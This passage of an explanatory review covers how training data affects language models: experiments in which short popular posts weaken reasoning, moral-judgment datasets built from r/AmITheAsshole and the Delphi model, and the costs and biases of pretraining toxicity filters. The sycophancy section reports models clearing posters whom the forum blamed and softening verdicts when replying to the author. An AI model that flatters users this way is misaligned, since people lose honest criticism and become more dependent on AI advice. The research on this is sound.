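| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 64.3 | 75.3 | – | – |

A model trained on short, popular posts scored 14.9 points lower on reasoning than one trained on long, ignored posts. Scores fell gradually, from 71.2 to 69.3 to 64.1, as the share of popular posts in the training mixture rose from 20 to 50 to 80 percent. The model trained on popular posts gave most of its wrong answers without first writing out any reasoning.

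Popularity mattered more for reasoning, while the damage to safety came mostly from short texts. When the researchers selected posts only by popularity, the popular set lowered reasoning by 16.6 points compared with the ignored set. Selecting only by length produced a difference of 10 points. For harmful requests, the difference was 6.4 points for popularity and 28.6 for length. The short popular posts were also angrier and more negative than the control posts, which may have contributed.

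Popularity explains only part of the damage. Training on ordinary web pages lowered reasoning scores by 10.6 points, more than training on long, unpopular tweets did. Training on short, popular posts lowered them by a further 9.4 points. Random tweets harmed the model's ability to find information in long texts almost as much as popular ones did, probably because most tweets are short.

The personality scores need even more caution. They come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that asks what a model would do in everyday situations. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on long posts that nobody had liked or shared. Popularity can't explain that increase, which is about half of the total rise to 75.7. Some of the increase may reflect less consistent answers, since a model that chose at random would also score well above 2.2.

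Short popular posts could have caused the further rise from 39.7 to 75.7, but the score did not rise steadily with the share of popular posts. Llama scored 29.4 after training on a mixture with half popular posts, which was lower than the control. The other three assistants showed no comparable rise. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1.1 after popular posts and 0.3 after the control posts, and Qwen 3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to about 2 or less after either set. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that short popular posts can weaken reasoning, but poor evidence that they make models in general more psychopathic.

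### Attempts to undo the damage

Xing and colleagues first tried to repair the Llama copy trained on popular posts without training it again. They asked it to criticize and revise its own answers, which made it skip less reasoning but left it with more errors. Critiques from a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, worked better, and after six rounds the damaged model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original. But GPT-4o mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes, so some of the improvement came from outside help.

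The researchers then retrained the damaged model on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular posts. This helped more than additional web pages or control tweets, but the model recovered only partly. The best repaired versions still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning (compared with about 20 before the repair) and 9 points below on long texts (compared with about 23). Their risk score for harmful requests was still 17.4 points higher than the original's (compared with about 27).

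The researchers interpret this as a lasting change inside the model. Training on web pages did not repair the damage, but that is weak evidence for a lasting change, because the same kind of training also made an undamaged Llama worse at reasoning. The size of the original damage also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate one tenth as high, which makes the adjustments at each step much smaller, the model trained on popular posts scored 46.3 on the science questions without written reasoning, compared with 41.6 at the usual rate and 47.5 for the original model. The lower rate also made the model learn less from the posts, so developers who used it would lose some of what they wanted the model to learn from new text.

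## Learning moral judgments from forum verdicts

Votes show which replies readers liked. On r/AmITheAsshole, readers also state who was in the wrong, so researchers have used the subreddit to train and test models that predict moral judgments.

Psychologists often study moral judgment with a small set of standard cases, such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. These cases are too few to train a model and unlike most conflicts people face. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* that everyday disputes tend to be about family, relationships, work or money. In one post they used, the writer asks whether it was wrong not to tell a partner about being a millionaire.

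*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) gives another reason to use a forum. Scenarios that researchers pay people to invent often contain accidental patterns that a model can exploit without learning the task. The subreddit is also large. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 22,451 posts and 684,360 direct replies from the second half of 2024 alone.

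### From a post to a training example

A poster starts the title with "AITA" ("am I the asshole") for something that has happened, or "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") for something they are considering, and then tells the story. Other users reply with one of five labels, usually adding their reasons. The shares below are of individual verdicts on 2,500 of the posts that Lourie and colleagues collected.

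| Label | Stands for | Who is in the wrong | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 54.4% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster | 29.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone | 4.8% |
| INFO | More information needed | Not yet clear | 2.1% |

Suppose the person with the hungry roommate posts "AITA for putting a lock on my fridge?" Ten users reply directly, six with NTA, two with ESH, one with NAH and one with INFO. Someone else answers one of these comments with "YTA". Under the method of Lourie and colleagues, the post becomes this record:

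```
Title:   AITA for putting a lock on my fridge?
Text:    (the poster's account)
Type:    HISTORICAL
Action:  putting a lock on my fridge
Scores:  AUTHOR 0, OTHER 6, EVERYBODY 2, NOBODY 1, INFO 1
Label:   OTHER
```

The "YTA" is missing because the method counts only direct replies to the post. Each counts once, regardless of upvotes. The researchers also restored each post's original wording from a copy that a bot leaves in the comments. Otherwise, a later note such as "Edit: fine, I'll take the lock off" could reveal the verdict to the model.

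A model trained on such records predicts the share of each label, not just the winner. If s is the share of users who chose a label and p is the share the model predicted, the penalty is

−Σ s × log p

summed over the five labels. A model that predicts the true shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent has a penalty of 1.09. A model that puts 96 percent on "other" and 1 percent on each remaining label has a penalty of 1.87, although it picks the right winner. Training therefore pushes a model to recognize when people disagree.

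A prediction of 50 percent could still mean either that users are likely to split evenly or that they are likely to agree on a verdict the model can't predict. Lourie and colleagues changed the form of the model's output so that it could distinguish these cases.

The verdict shares are rough estimates of what all users think. The corpus has 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts, but half of the stories have eight verdicts or fewer. If 60 percent of all users would clear a poster and 40 percent would blame them, eight users picked at random would favor blame about 17 percent of the time and split evenly another 23 percent.

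The full stories were very difficult for the language models of 2020, which did considerably better on simple comparisons of two actions. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was understanding a complicated story rather than knowing basic norms.

### Whose judgments the datasets contain

The researchers made those simple comparisons, called Dilemmas, by taking short actions from post titles and pairing them at random. At least five paid workers, rather than the forum, then chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

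*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses forums only as a source of situations. Its 104,000 one-sentence situations include 30,000 titles from r/AmITheAsshole and 32,000 from r/confessions, where people admit to things they have done. The rest came from an advice column and a collection of short stories. Paid workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The researchers asked them to explain basic norms as they would to a five-year-old. Workers who received the title about the fridge, without the poster's account or the forum's verdict, might write that it is wrong to eat other people's food, or that it is okay to protect your belongings.

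ETHICS, a test that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, covers several ethical theories and has a separate part on commonsense morality. Paid workers wrote and labeled the short scenarios in that part. The long scenarios are posts from r/AmITheAsshole, labeled with the forum's verdicts. The researchers kept only posts on which users strongly agreed.

The Commonsense Norm Bank, built for Delphi, combines 1.7 million judgments from several such datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry 101, and another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, which builds on Social Chemistry 101. Smaller numbers come from ETHICS, from which only the short commonsense scenarios were used, and from a collection of social media posts that annotators had checked for prejudice.

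| Dataset | Source of the situations | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Scruples, full stories | r/AmITheAsshole | Users of r/AmITheAsshole |
| Scruples, Dilemmas | Actions in r/AmITheAsshole titles | Paid workers |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Reddit titles (60%), an advice column and short stories | Paid workers |
| ETHICS, short commonsense scenarios | Paid workers | Paid workers |
| ETHICS, long commonsense scenarios | r/AmITheAsshole | Users of r/AmITheAsshole |
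| Norm Bank | Mostly Social Chemistry 101 | Paid workers |

Delphi therefore learned about many situations from forums, but not the forums' verdicts on them. If each Social Chemistry situation produced a similar number of entries, Reddit titles account for about half of the Norm Bank. The model learned the moral judgments of paid workers instead of those of Reddit users who chose to comment. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes these workers as mainly educated, white and American.

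The Norm Bank also contains far fewer than 1.7 million independent opinions, because its developers turned statements into questions, combined actions with different contexts, and reversed rules to create wrong statements for the model to correct. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind".

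### Delphi's accuracy and failures

Delphi has 11 billion parameters and builds on T5, a Google language model. It labels "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

On new examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi was right 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3 and 79.5 percent for GPT-4. The comparison favors Delphi because it had trained on similar examples, and GPT-3 reached 82.8 percent once its prompt included some. Paid workers also decided whether Delphi's answers were plausible, so the score mostly measures agreement with people like those who supplied the training data.

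The Allen Institute for AI released a public demonstration of Delphi in October 2021, and people soon found answers that were racist, sexist or favorable to genocide. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, and rated it as unacceptable only at $15 billion. The institute added a disclaimer within days and later required users to accept terms before asking questions. The demonstration eventually received more than four million questions.

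Many errors came from small changes in wording. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes examples that Delphi's developers had published themselves. Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs". It rated torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but as okay "if others don't see it". A model can have a high average score despite such errors because ordinary test questions rarely include wording that triggers them.

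Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi for prejudice more systematically. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with a statement. Delphi made errors in 1.3 percent of cases overall, but in about 6 percent for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Changing "have" to "should have" reduced the overall rate to 0.2 percent. Delphi may have treated some of the original sentences as descriptions of the world, in which poor people's rights often go unprotected. Delphi also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

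### Whether average opinion is ethics

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy would not solve Delphi's basic problem. They compare Delphi to a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was almost exactly right. The average worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. Moral questions have no such measurement, and majorities have accepted slavery and persecuted homosexuals. Societies changed these views through argument and dissent, which averaging removes.

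Talat and colleagues' second objection is that Delphi prescribes norms, whatever its developers intend, and that nobody can be held to account for them. The developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it records what people believe without claiming that they are right. But a user who asks whether an action is acceptable receives the answer "it's wrong", not "most of our annotators thought it was wrong". Talat and colleagues add that many of Delphi's answers aren't about morality. Its answer that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy, for instance, is medical advice.

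Jiang and colleagues, by then including the philosopher Regina Rini, answered these objections in a revised preprint and in the version published in 2025. They argue that learning from many people's judgments leaves less room for researchers to impose their own values than starting from a few principles would. They also say that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

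The researchers largely agree with their critics about prejudice. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for common patterns in many people's moral judgments, and later added that principles of justice must sometimes overrule those patterns. They tried two versions of this idea. Training Delphi further on judgments of 78,000 questions from the public demonstration, many about race, gender and other identities, lowered its error rate on the human rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. A second system, which combined Delphi's answers with rules such as "do not kill", scored 3.7 points higher on extreme questions and 2 points lower on the Norm Bank.

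These changes address the criticism about prejudice better than the one about authority, because someone still has to choose the extra questions and the rules. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether a better system should ever give people moral advice.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* defends crowdsourcing for easy cases with Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but this falls to about 2 percent if each person's chance is only 40 percent. The argument therefore requires that ordinary people judge independently and are usually right about the question. It also assumes that a right answer exists, which Talat and colleagues dispute.

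### Why forum verdicts are skewed

Forum verdicts are a poor fit for the theorem. Commenters know only the poster's side of the story, and the roommate might describe the fridge very differently. The commenters also choose which posts to judge, and Reddit's users are younger, more educated and more liberal than the US public.

Most verdicts favor the poster. In the posts from late 2024, Russo and colleagues found that 63 percent of verdicts were "not the asshole" and 27 percent were "you're the asshole". (They also report that these two labels make up 98.6 percent of verdicts, but the two figures add up to 90.) Posters may present themselves favorably, or people who are clearly in the wrong may be less likely to ask. A program that always cleared the poster would agree with about 70 percent of the verdicts that use these two labels, so a model's accuracy on the forum means little unless it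 is compared with that baseline.

Commenters can also read earlier verdicts before giving their own. Chen and colleagues tested how much such information affects people's judgments in an experiment with 2,159 participants and 135 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. Each participant judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. They then either received information about the forum's verdicts or did an unrelated task, and judged again.

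| Information about the forum | Changed verdict or became less confident |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% |
| How users had split | 15.9% |
| Both | 12.1% |

The information also made some people more confident. Among those who could still become more confident, 21 to 26 percent did after receiving the information, compared with 8.6 percent without it. When participants had both kinds of information, confidence on their own side was still clearly linked to keeping their position, but confidence on the other side no longer had a clear effect.

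Because the researchers assigned the information at random, the experiment is good evidence that other people's verdicts influence moral judgments even without any arguments. It doesn't show how much this influence distorts the subreddit's totals. The effect could well be larger on the forum, because participants gave a first verdict before learning what others thought, while forum users can read the comments and the arguments in them first. Ten verdicts on the forum may therefore carry less information than ten independent opinions, and a model trained only on the totals has no data that would distinguish the two.

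### How current models compare with the forum

Russo and colleagues compared models with the distribution of human verdicts on each dilemma rather than with the majority verdict. They selected 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, and reduced the labels to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". They asked each of ten models for as many judgments per dilemma as people had given. If 60 percent of the human judgments and 90 percent of a model's judgments were "acceptable", the gap between them was 0.30.

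The average gap was about 0.25 for the best OpenAI models and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models. Mixing the answers of all ten models reduced the gap to 0.22. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed, but reached 0.34 for the OpenAI models on the most divided dilemmas.

Some of this increase would occur even if a model always gave the majority's verdict. Its gap would be 0.05 when 95 percent of people agreed and 0.45 when 55 percent did. The result is stronger evidence that models present divided questions as settled, usually by answering "acceptable", than that they give the wrong verdict.

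Models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The ten values they cited most, led by personal autonomy, made up 82 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for people's ten most common values. Prompting the models with values that people often raise on the same topic improved their match with human verdicts by 64 percent, but these prompts included information from the forum's own comments.

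A model's verdict can also depend on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each in eleven ways without changing the underlying conflict. Four other models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, then judged the originals and the rewrites, producing 129,156 judgments of the rewrites alone.

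Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. This is within the range of 4 to 13 percent at which the models gave different verdicts on identical text. Rewriting the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3 percent. Models blamed the narrator more if the story mentioned that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. A claim such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often increased the blame too.

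The form of the question made the largest difference. The researchers asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or gave no instructions. Only 35.7 percent of verdicts were the same in all three cases. Part of the disagreement may come from the program that sorted the free-form answers into categories, since two human annotators agreed on only 66 percent of a sample chosen to include difficult cases. But verdicts from the two structured formats also matched only 67.6 percent of the time.

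Irrelevant material can have a similar effect. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short unrelated stories, for example about a bad smell, before questions from the Norm Bank. Unpleasant stories made Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 48 percentage points more likely to call an action wrong. On 250 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, verdicts also shifted, but in no consistent direction.

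People's judgments also vary with mood and wording, and neither study gave the altered stories to human judges. Still, the findings show that a single score for agreement with the forum describes a model's judgments under one set of instructions rather than a stable moral view.

### Siding with the poster

Models differ in how often they judge a poster not to be at fault. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) gave three models the 1,000 posts from early 2025 on which users disagreed most. Before any debate, GPT-4.1 chose "not the asshole" for 79 to 85 percent of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about 55 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash for just over half. When the models answered in turn, earlier models' answers strongly influenced the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

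Social sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user instead of offering honest criticism. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures it partly on posts where the forum had blamed the poster. This makes the results harder to interpret, because every wrong verdict on such a post favors the poster, even if the model errs at random. Another of its tests avoids the problem by retelling a conflict from the other person's side. A model that tells both people they are not at fault is probably agreeing with whoever is speaking. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's summary, models told both people this in nearly half of cases.

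*ELEPHANT* also found that models were more likely than average to recognize that a poster was at fault if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and less likely if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The forum's verdicts show the same pattern, but it was stronger in the models' judgments.

The tendency persists in somewhat newer models. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged a post as outside evaluators with how they replied to its author. When replying to the author, all seven switched from blaming to clearing the poster significantly more often than the reverse. The models could evidently reach the harsher verdict but were less likely to give it to the poster.

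The tendency to validate posters whom the forum blamed does not seem to come mainly from forum text, at least in one model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, after successive stages of training, using 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. The base model validated the poster in 14 percent of its answers, although the researchers could use only about a third of those answers. The share was 5 percent after midtraining and rose to 62 percent after training on example answers, which taught the model to answer as an assistant. Training on preferences then lowered it to 52 percent.

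However, validation depends partly on tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human comments to engage more openly with the poster's view while keeping their conclusions, and the rewritten comments scored higher on sycophancy. A reply can acknowledge that living with the roommate must be frustrating and still call the lock a bad idea.

A wrongly favorable verdict can affect what people do next. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) chose four posts for a user experiment because the top comment on each blamed the poster and GPT-4o did not. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) summarizes such research as showing that sycophantic answers make people less willing to repair conflicts and more dependent on AI advice. The paper also uses posts from the subreddit to train models to be less sycophantic.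 It cautions that success means moving closer to its chosen targets, which may not be the best answers for the user.

### Memory or judgment

A model can agree with the forum because its training data included the same post and replies, which researchers call contamination. This matters most for older collections such as Scruples, whose posts date from November 2018 to April 2019 and have circulated in public archives for years. How much a model can memorize also depends on the format of its corpus. Dolma, for instance, stores posts and comments as separate documents, so a model trained only on its Reddit portion would rarely process a story together with its verdict.

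As a precaution, Russo and colleagues used posts from July to December 2024, after the training cutoff of the OpenAI models they tested. They also had GPT-4o mini retell each dilemma without the forum's typical language, then asked the same model three times whether the new version appeared to come from r/AmITheAsshole. They kept only the 7.2 percent of posts that it never recognized.

The model had not necessarily memorized the other 93 percent, since posts written after its training data ended could not have been in that data. More likely, it recognized the genre, in which someone describes a family or household quarrel and asks who is to blame. A model that answered yes to almost any personal dilemma would have produced the same figure. The filter also leaves only the dilemmas least typical of the forum, so results on them may not apply to ordinary posts.

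Testing a model on recent posts prevents it from recalling a particular thread, but a new quarrel over a roommate's food may closely resemble hundreds of older ones whose verdicts the model has learned. This knowledge is useful if the model is meant to predict what Reddit users will think, but misleading if researchers treat agreement with the forum as evidence that the model reached the same judgment independently. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, rewriting posts to remove the forum's style changed many more verdicts than trivial edits did, which suggests that familiarity with the genre matters. But those rewrites also changed the narrator's voice, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

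## What filtering removes and what it costs

If a model learns hostile language from hostile text, removing that text before pretraining should leave the model less hostility to imitate. Gehman and colleagues found support for this idea when they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents. But developers have to find the hostile passages among billions of pages, and the model also loses whatever they delete by mistake, such as a news report about a racist attack or a health page that mentions sex.

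### From blocked websites to AI judges

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and their corpora. The filtering methods in these reports differ greatly in precision.

A source blocklist, such as GPT-2's or Dolma's list of subreddits, is cheap but crude, because it ignores what each text says.

Word lists at least filter documents by their text. Google used the best-known list to build C4, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and removed any document that contained even one listed word. The list includes slurs, but also the word "sex". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), it originally kept offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

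A toxicity classifier scores a whole sentence or document, so it can take combinations of words into account. A large language model can also label pages using a written definition of harmful text. This is the most flexible method, but it uses the most compute. Researchers have therefore had a large model label a sample and then trained a small classifier on those labels to handle the rest of the corpus.

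Suppose the thread about the roommate contains three more comments. One calls the poster an "idiot" but gives good advice. Another politely claims that everyone from a certain country steals. The third quotes a slur that a former roommate used against the commenter. A list of slurs would remove only the third comment, which the victim wrote. A toxicity classifier would probably remove the first and perhaps the third. A good language model judge could remove the second, and could keep the third because it can distinguish using a slur from quoting one.

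Outsiders often can't tell which method a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harmful text in the reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They argue that developers have lost interest in such filtering and now rely more on post-training.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each text x a score s(x), and the developer chooses a threshold t:

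remove x if s(x) > t

A lower threshold removes more toxic text but also more harmless text. Because most pages are harmless, a filter can easily remove more harmless text than toxic text. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, estimated that 2.1 to 4.1 percent of pages in three large web collections were toxic. Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 pages are toxic and a developer compares two thresholds.

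| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages removed | 2,400 of 3,000 (80%) | 1,500 of 3,000 (50%) |
| Harmless pages removed | 4,850 of 97,000 (5%) | 970 of 97,000 (1%) |
| Harmless share of all removed pages | 67% | 39% |
| Toxic pages left in the corpus | 600 | 1,500 |

At the lower threshold, the classifier removes only one in twenty harmless pages, yet two thirds of the pages it removes are harmless. That share depends heavily on how much of the source is toxic. If a third of the posts on a message board were toxic, as may be the case on 4chan's /pol/, only 11 percent of the removed posts would be harmless at the same error rates.

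*Dolma* tested two toxicity thresholds on web pages, 0.4 and 0.0004. The filter scored each sentence with two classifiers trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected and labeled, then deleted sentences above the threshold. Because most scores were close to 0 or 1, the 0.4 threshold removed mainly sentences scored as clearly toxic, while the 0.0004 threshold also removed sentences with the slightest sign of toxicity.

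| Threshold | Text removed | Benchmark results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Generally worse |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | Generally better |

The developers chose 0.4 anyway, because they wanted a corpus of two to three trillion tokens. Their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates mostly removed different text, so together they removed more than expected. For later versions, they planned to start with more web pages and use stricter thresholds.

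As in Dolma's comparison of thread layouts, the benchmarks did not measure toxic output. A sentence that scores 0.001 is unlikely to be an insult, so the stricter filter may have helped by removing advertising or other low-quality text that slightly resembled toxic comments. The researchers did not examine this.

### The Pretrainer's Guide

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect on toxic output directly. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, they trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and changed one feature of the corpus at a time. They used a version of C4 made without the word-list filter, and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, code and web pages.

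For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective and removed those above one of five thresholds. They also tried C4's word list and an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents instead. Each model then took three kinds of test:

- completing prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and prompts about gender, race and religion
- recognizing hateful or offensive statements
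- answering questions from about 30 datasets.

Before the recognition and question-answering tests, the researchers trained every model on examples of the task. The table shows the results for C4 as percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic text removed) | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
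| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | – |

Stricter filtering reduced toxic output. With the strictest filter, the toxicity figure fell from 41.8 to 19.8 percent for harmless prompts and from 84.6 to 55.0 percent for toxic prompts. The effect was smaller on the Pile, where the same threshold reduced toxic output by 31 percent. The word list removed 21 percent of C4 for about the same benefit as the classifier achieved by removing 14 percent at a threshold of 0.7. However, this comparison favors the classifier, which is based on Perspective, because Perspective also scored the models' output.

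Filtering only slightly reduced accuracy in recognizing toxicity at all but the strictest threshold. Most of the additional loss at that threshold was on DynaHate, a collection of statements designed to be difficult for hate speech detectors. Accuracy on its hardest part fell from 84.2 to 75.6 percent, while accuracy on ToxiGen fell by less than a percentage point.

The smaller losses are somewhat uncertain because Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 also differ by up to 1.9 points on the recognition tests, which is about as large as many of the losses. But performance fell at nearly every step toward stricter filtering on both C4 and the Pile, which is unlikely to be chance.

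The researchers caution that the filtered models may have done worse at question answering simply because they had less text to learn from. But less text doesn't always lower the scores, since a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 still raised the question-answering average by 0.7 percent. To separate the effect of the amount of text removed from the effect of its content, the researchers would have to train a model on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random.

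The Dolma test seems to contradict this result, since its stricter toxicity filter improved benchmark scores. But Dolma's software deleted individual sentences and kept the rest of the page, whereas Longpre and colleagues removed entire documents, including any useful information in them. The two experiments also used different classifiers and tests. The effect of filtering on a model's knowledge therefore depends on how developers filter.

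Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize the ability to recognize toxicity during pretraining and reduce toxic output afterward. This is a judgment about priorities that assumes later training works well enough. A developer who expects people to use the base model directly could reasonably prefer a threshold of 0.5, which reduced toxic output by a third and lowered each of the other measures by about 2 percent.

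### High quality is not low toxicity

In the Pretrainer's Guide, quality filters raised toxic output by 7 to 11 percent, even though they favor pages that resemble trusted text such as Wikipedia and books. Some of this increase may be noise, because the paper includes two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ in toxic output. With the other set as the baseline, the increase would be about 3 to 6 percent.

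The two filters differ partly because of books, which scored high for quality but also contained the most profane and sexual language in the Pile. Removing books lowered toxic output by 6 percent, and removing web pages linked from Reddit lowered it by 5 percent. Removing a group of sources that included chat logs, emails and Hacker News made almost no difference, but that group was only about 1 percent of the text and contained no Reddit comments.

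Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar pattern when they tested filters on Common Crawl. A quality filter trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 55 percent of the sentences they examined but 69 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Research cited in *BLOOM* (2022), which describes an open multilingual model, also associates using Reddit links as a sign of quality with models that favor US-centric views.

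### Whose text disappears

A filter's mistakes affect some groups more than others. C4's word list removes a disproportionate amount of African American English, the variety of English used by many Black Americans. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared C4 with a copy made without the list. The list reduced the total number of documents by about 8 percent, from 395 million to 365 million. It reduced the number that a dialect classifier identified as African American English by 37 percent, from 447,032 to 280,604.

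The classifier makes many mistakes, so the 37 percent is a rough estimate. Native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the sampled texts, and many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Explicit song lyrics probably account for some of the removed documents. Most of the 16 automated filters tested were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans.

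Keeping all African American English text would not guarantee a fair picture. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the texts in C4 that use the dialect may be inappropriate for a model to reproduce and may reinforce stereotypes. But the three annotators barely agreed on these judgments, even though all were native speakers.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues explain how classifiers acquire such biases in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mislabel it as toxic. Abusive comments also frequently target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to treat the dialect or the words as signs of toxicity.

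The researchers tested the effects of four methods for making GPT-2 less toxic. One was further training on non-toxic comments, and the others used a classifier or a second model to influence or select GPT-2's output. One of the four methods made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those that mentioned minority identities. Perplexity rose 4.3-fold on those tweets, compared with 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

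Crowdworkers also compared the altered models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. When the tweet was in African American English, the altered models were more likely to change the subject. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect might have to change how they write to get useful answers.

The four methods altered a finished model rather than filtering its training data, so their results don't measure the effect of a pretraining filter. But all four relied on Jigsaw comments labeled for toxicity, and Dolma's classifiers were also trained on Jigsaw comments. A filter trained on similar labels is likely to make similar mistakes.

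### Two audits of pretraining filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, each containing about 128,000 mentions of people listed in the online database Wikidata. They divided the people by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities in Western countries. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

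| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (a list focused on slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (used for the Pile) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
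| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Most of the five filters aimed at harmful text removed women's names more often than men's. The difference was large for C4's list and two of the classifiers but negligible for Perspective. Subject matter explains part of the difference, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The researchers acknowledge that removing such text is not necessarily bad. Removing it still changes how often women appear in the training data, and in what roles.

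The filters also often flagged different sentences as harmful. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of those that Dolma's classifier had flagged. A developer who chooses a filter is therefore also choosing a definition of harm, even if only implicitly.

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are programs that block harmful prompts or answers once a model is in use. The table shows how often each filter flagged sentences mentioning different groups.

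| Filter | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
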